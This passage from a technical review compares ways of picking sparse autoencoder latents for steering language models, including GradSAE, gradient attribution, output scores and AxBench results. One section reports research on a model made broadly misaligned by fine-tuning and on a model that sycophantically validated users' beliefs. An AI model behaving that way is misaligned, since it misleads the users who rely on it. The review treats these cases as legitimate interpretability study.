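GradSAE scores higher than activation ranking at every K, but steering rarely works with either method. Most of the exact-match scores are consistent with a sample of 502 questions. If that was the sample size, GradSAE's best result is about 40 successes, compared with 23 for activation ranking. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. At K=1, GradSAE leads by only two questions, 23 to 21.

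Shu and colleagues ran the experiment with one fixed random seed, so the scores don't show how much the results depend on which question they drew. Some SAE measurements are sensitive to the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a score based on ablating 50 latents had a standard deviation across five seeds equal to 23% of its mean.

The authors also ran the steering test only at layer 9 of Gemma, so their conclusion that the results generalise across SAEs applies to ablation but not to steering.

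### Why did steering get worse with more latents?

Both methods do best at K=10 and get worse at higher K. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's reconstruction, saying that replacing more of the top latents makes it less accurate until the output becomes incoherent. This is plausible given how sensitive models can be to errors in the residual stream, but the authors don't report how often the output was incoherent.

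Activation ranking's score of 0.20% may mainly reflect how few latents the swap changed. At K=50%, its top sets for two questions about the same passage are 89.91% identical, because most of the text is the same. About 46 of its roughly 51 latents are therefore in both sets, so the swap removes them and then puts them back. GradSAE's top sets overlap by 50.46%, so the swap changes about half of its latents.

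If the output collapses, the model should produce nonsense. If the swap changes too little, the model should keep answering the original question, provided that the values put back are close to the ones removed. Counting how often the model still gave its original answer would help distinguish these two explanations.

The design also combines two interventions, removing some latents and adding others. At K=10, ablating GradSAE's top set alone destroys almost half of the original answers, while ablating the ten most active latents destroys only 8%. GradSAE may therefore steer better partly because it removes the old answer more effectively, rather than because it supplies better latents for the new one. One could check this by removing the same latents under both methods and varying only the ones added.

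Some of the successes may not come from the added latents. If the swap removes information about the original question but not about the passage, the model may output another prominent phrase from the passage. That phrase could happen to answer the second question, since crowdworkers tend to write questions about prominent phrases. Using latents from a third question about the same passage would show how often the second question's answer appears by chance. The bottom sets scored zero at every K, but they can't show this because swapping them left the model's output unchanged.

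These results weakly support the hypothesis that only latents with high influence are effective for steering. They suggest that influential latents steer somewhat better than active ones in this setting, but not that only influential latents work, since activation ranking also produced some successes and did nearly as well as GradSAE with a single latent. Testing that claim would require strongly activating latents with low influence and checking whether the output moves towards the desired answer. The bottom sets don't test this, because Shu and colleagues inserted those latents at the values they already had on the other question, and under activation ranking these values were close to zero.

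## Does choosing latents by their effect on the output improve steering?

Later work mostly supports choosing latents for steering by their effect on the output rather than by the size of their activations, although one of the more successful recent methods relies almost entirely on activations. But GradSAE estimates a latent's effect at its current activation, while steering depends on the effect of increasing that activation.

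### What activations leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that statistics on activations can't, in general, predict what an intervention will do, even when those statistics also use the model's outputs. They cite GradSAE as an example of gradient-based selection.

Suppose two latents always fire together, with equal activations, but only one affects the answer. Across ordinary prompts, both correlate equally well with the answer's score, so these data can't show which latent matters. Steering activates one latent without the other, which moves the model's internal vector in a direction the data never cover. The gradient shows which latent matters because it comes from the model's own computation.

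More data helps only if the new prompts vary in the direction of the intervention. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most eleven prompts that shared an answer and a length. The differences between eleven vectors span at most ten dimensions, while the vectors have hundreds or thousands. Over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering change lay outside the span of these differences. This was almost inevitable with such small groups, so the figure doesn't show how serious the problem is with a million prompts.

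They test GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They compare gradient estimates with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from the model's vector at the last token, measured along a latent's decoder direction. For ablations, their gradient estimate is essentially GradSAE's score with the sign reversed.

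In single-latent ablations, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe had it in 17–35%. Random guessing would get about half right. The probe did worse because it reads only the last token. If a latent is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as a miss.

The gradient was less reliable at estimating the size of the effects. Within a task, its estimates correlated with the real effects at an average of 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models. Shu and colleagues also relied mainly on a Gemma 2 model, so the exact order of GradSAE's rankings may be unreliable.

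Guo and colleagues also used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them on new prompts. The latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by the probe, a correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than those chosen by difference in mean activation in 24 combinations, and than those chosen by FDFI, a statistical method that allows for dependence between latents, in 23. But the advantage over FDFI could be due to chance, and FDFI did better on average on Gemma 2 2B, so at least one method without gradients may be competitive.

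Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results, though they had planned the single-latent ablations in advance. The comparison also counts large effects in either direction, so the sets chosen by gradient can include latents that work against the answer, which GradSAE would discard.

### How far can a gradient predict steering?

For very small pushes along a latent's decoder direction, the gradient predicted the effect of steering almost perfectly. This is close to true by definition. Practical steering uses larger pushes, which Guo and colleagues tested in another post hoc analysis. They counted how often each method ranked first the latent with the largest steering effect per unit of push, out of 28 combinations of model and task:

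| Size of push | Gradient | Probe | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing at random would succeed about 3.3 times. The gradient is clearly useful for pushes up to about twice the latent's maximum activation, but it does little better than chance at five times the maximum. For pushes that large, its estimate was off by more than half for 65–74% of the latents FDFI selected, compared with 4–24% at the maximum.

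These results support ranking latents by the gradient alone rather than by GradSAE's score. If steering changes each latent by the same amount, a latent's estimated effect is that amount times its gradient, and the estimate doesn't include the latent's current activation.

### Latents that did cause an output and latents that could

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish latents that caused an output from latents that could cause it. Activation times gradient finds the first kind, because a latent must be both active and influential to score highly. The gradient alone finds the second kind, including latents that are currently inactive, and they consider it better for steering towards a given output.

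Suppose one latent has an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.1, while another is inactive but has a gradient of 0.9. GradSAE gives the active latent a score of 0.6 (6 × 0.1) and the inactive one a score of zero. If the gradients stay constant, raising the active latent by 5 would add 0.5 to the answer's score, while raising the inactive one by 5 would add 4.5. The inactive latent contributed nothing to the answer, so it makes sense to ignore it when explaining that answer, but it could be the better latent to steer with.

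Shu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking their steering latents from a question that the model already answers in the desired way. But the method needs such a question, which may not exist if the model never produces the desired output.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing mainly wanted to explain bad behaviour. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to good answers and sometimes to bad ones. For each completion, they scored latents on the prompt's tokens, then picked the 100 latents with the largest difference in score between the bad and good completions. In a second case, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

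Their score differs slightly from GradSAE's. It compares the latent with its average level instead of zero, and measures the model's vector along the decoder direction instead of using the SAE's activation. A latent the SAE counts as inactive can therefore still get a score.

They tested each selected latent by steering with it and having GPT-5 grade the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average change was larger.

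The same latent had the highest attribution score in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either top 100. It activated most strongly on long political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" latent. A label based only on the passages that activated it would have left out much of what it does.

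This is better evidence about steering than GradSAE's own experiment, because the researchers tested the latents on newly generated text and also in a different model. But the two selections differ in more than the use of gradients. The attribution scores compare good and bad completions from one model, while the activation scores compare two models, which may differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. A fairer test would rank latents by how much their activations differ between the good and bad completions. The activations would have to be measured on the completions, since those on the shared prompt are identical. The study also recommends using the gradient alone for steering, but it supports this only with an argument and didn't test it.

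*MoRFI* (2026) also found that large activation differences between two versions of a model are a poor guide to which latents to steer. Most of the latents that ranked highly by this measure but were rejected by the paper's method didn't improve accuracy when used for steering. Five of the twelve latents that the method did use weren't in the activation ranking's top set. However, the method looks for latents whose activations consistently rise or fall, so the result doesn't show that gradients would do better.

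### Testing each latent on a neutral prompt

Another approach is to turn a latent up and see what happens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose an "output score" that works like this:

1. Convert the latent's decoder direction directly into scores for every token, using the model's own output layer, and keep the top 20 tokens. (This technique is called the logit lens.)
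2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token, and record its probability p and its rank r.
4. Compute (1 − r/V) × p, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

Since V is very large, the first factor is almost 1 for a token near the top of the ranking, so a latent's output score is roughly the probability that the model continues with one of the latent's own words. On a neutral prompt, the quantity subtracted in the last step is usually tiny, so one forward pass is enough.

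For example, a latent in layer 22 with "hair" among its top tokens has an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model continues the prompt "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair is a mess. A latent in layer 8 for the word "primary" has an output score of almost zero, and strong steering only makes the model repeat "school".

The "primary" latent has a high input score. A latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are also among its 20 logit-lens tokens. Arad and colleagues found that few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, high input scores are typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores are typical of the last third. Their findings suggest that few latents in layer 9 of 42 are good for steering. Shu and colleagues' main steering results come from that layer, which might be one reason their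 success rates were so low.

GradSAE estimates which latents contributed to a particular answer on a particular prompt, so its ranking changes with both. The output score describes a latent's general effect, so it needs to be computed only once and can be used for latents that are inactive on the prompt. Because it uses a real, large intervention, it also avoids the inaccuracy of gradients for large changes. But it doesn't help explain a particular answer, and it can miss latents whose effects are hard to express as a short list of words, such as a change in tone.

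Arad and colleagues' method is also slower. It took about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, so scoring an SAE with 131,000 latents would take roughly nine days. GradSAE scores all the latents in a single backward pass, but only for one prompt.

### How much does the output score help?

Arad and colleagues first counted how often steered texts contained the latent's 20 tokens. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average count from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. This test favours their method, because the output score already measures how likely the model is to produce those tokens.

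AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is more independent. It steers a model towards a concept while the model follows an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B Instruct:

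| Layer | SAE score published with AxBench | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering gives "2–3x improvements", but the baseline for that figure is the lower, unfiltered scores published with AxBench. In their replication, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Most of the improvement over the published score at layer 31 was there before filtering, which they suggest might be due to their different sample of instructions or the instability of the model acting as judge. Asking the model to include the concept still scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

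Filtering also changes which concepts go into the average. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent removes its concept too. The average of 0.293 covers all the concepts at layer 20, while 0.546 covers only those whose latents passed. The remaining concepts may be easier for any method, for instance because they are simple words rather than abstract patterns. Scoring prompting and the other methods on those same concepts would test this. The result shows that the output score can predict which latents will steer well. Someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept also needs a way to find a better latent when the assigned one fails, and the result doesn't show that the score can do this.

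Selecting latents by both their inputs and their effects may work better than using the output score alone. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent does to the output and how the two are related. On AxBench, the agent chose better latents for steering than filtering by output score did. For 70.7% of the latents whose inputs and effects it could both describe reliably, the text that activated the latent differed in meaning from the output the latent promoted.

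### Can activations be enough?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got good steering results by choosing latents mainly by their activations. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They scored each pair of latent and tag by how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fires predicts the tag, with a heavy penalty for latents that also fire on posts without the tag. They kept the 50 best matches among tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score of at least 0.001.

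On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on AxBench. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, scores about 0.6. Steering with these latents did much better than the SAE results published with AxBench, but worse than prompting. Removing the output-score requirement made little difference. Latents selected without it still steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original labels, so the improvement didn't come only from better labels.

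This result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' proof, which shows only that activations don't guarantee an effect. But it weakens the practical case for gradients when the goal is to make a model write about a topic and good labelled data are available. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test a gradient ranking, which might have improved their results further. Their output-score threshold was also a hundred times lower than the one that worked best for Arad and colleagues, so removing it wasn't a strong test of selection by effect.

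The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the filtered AxBench scores. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that best matched a latent, while LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the original concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler. The method didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also start from activations but take similar latents into account. An SAE often splits one concept among several latents, and some that would be useful for steering may rank low. Their method takes the highest-ranked latents under an existing activation statistic, then adds latents with similar decoder directions from a larger pool, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

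They tested adding neighbours with four activation statistics on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, on three tasks, including making text less toxic. It raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. The largest gain was from 80.80% to 85.30%, for removing toxicity from Llama 2's output. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, success rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, again mostly by small amounts.

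Liu and colleagues didn't test gradients, but GradSAE has the weakness they describe, since it also scores latents one at a time. If a concept is split between two latents and only one is active on the prompt, GradSAE gives the other a score of zero. Ranking by the gradient alone would do better if the two latents' decoder directions were almost the same, because their gradients would be almost the same. But the neighbours in Liu and colleagues' examples had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, so their gradients could be very different.

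A latent that strongly affects the desired output can also have unwanted effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent the effects were across texts and how much other latents changed. Measures such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to others predicted these side effects better than the size of its activations did. The best predictor varied between models, so anyone choosing latents for a new model would have to check which predictor works for it.
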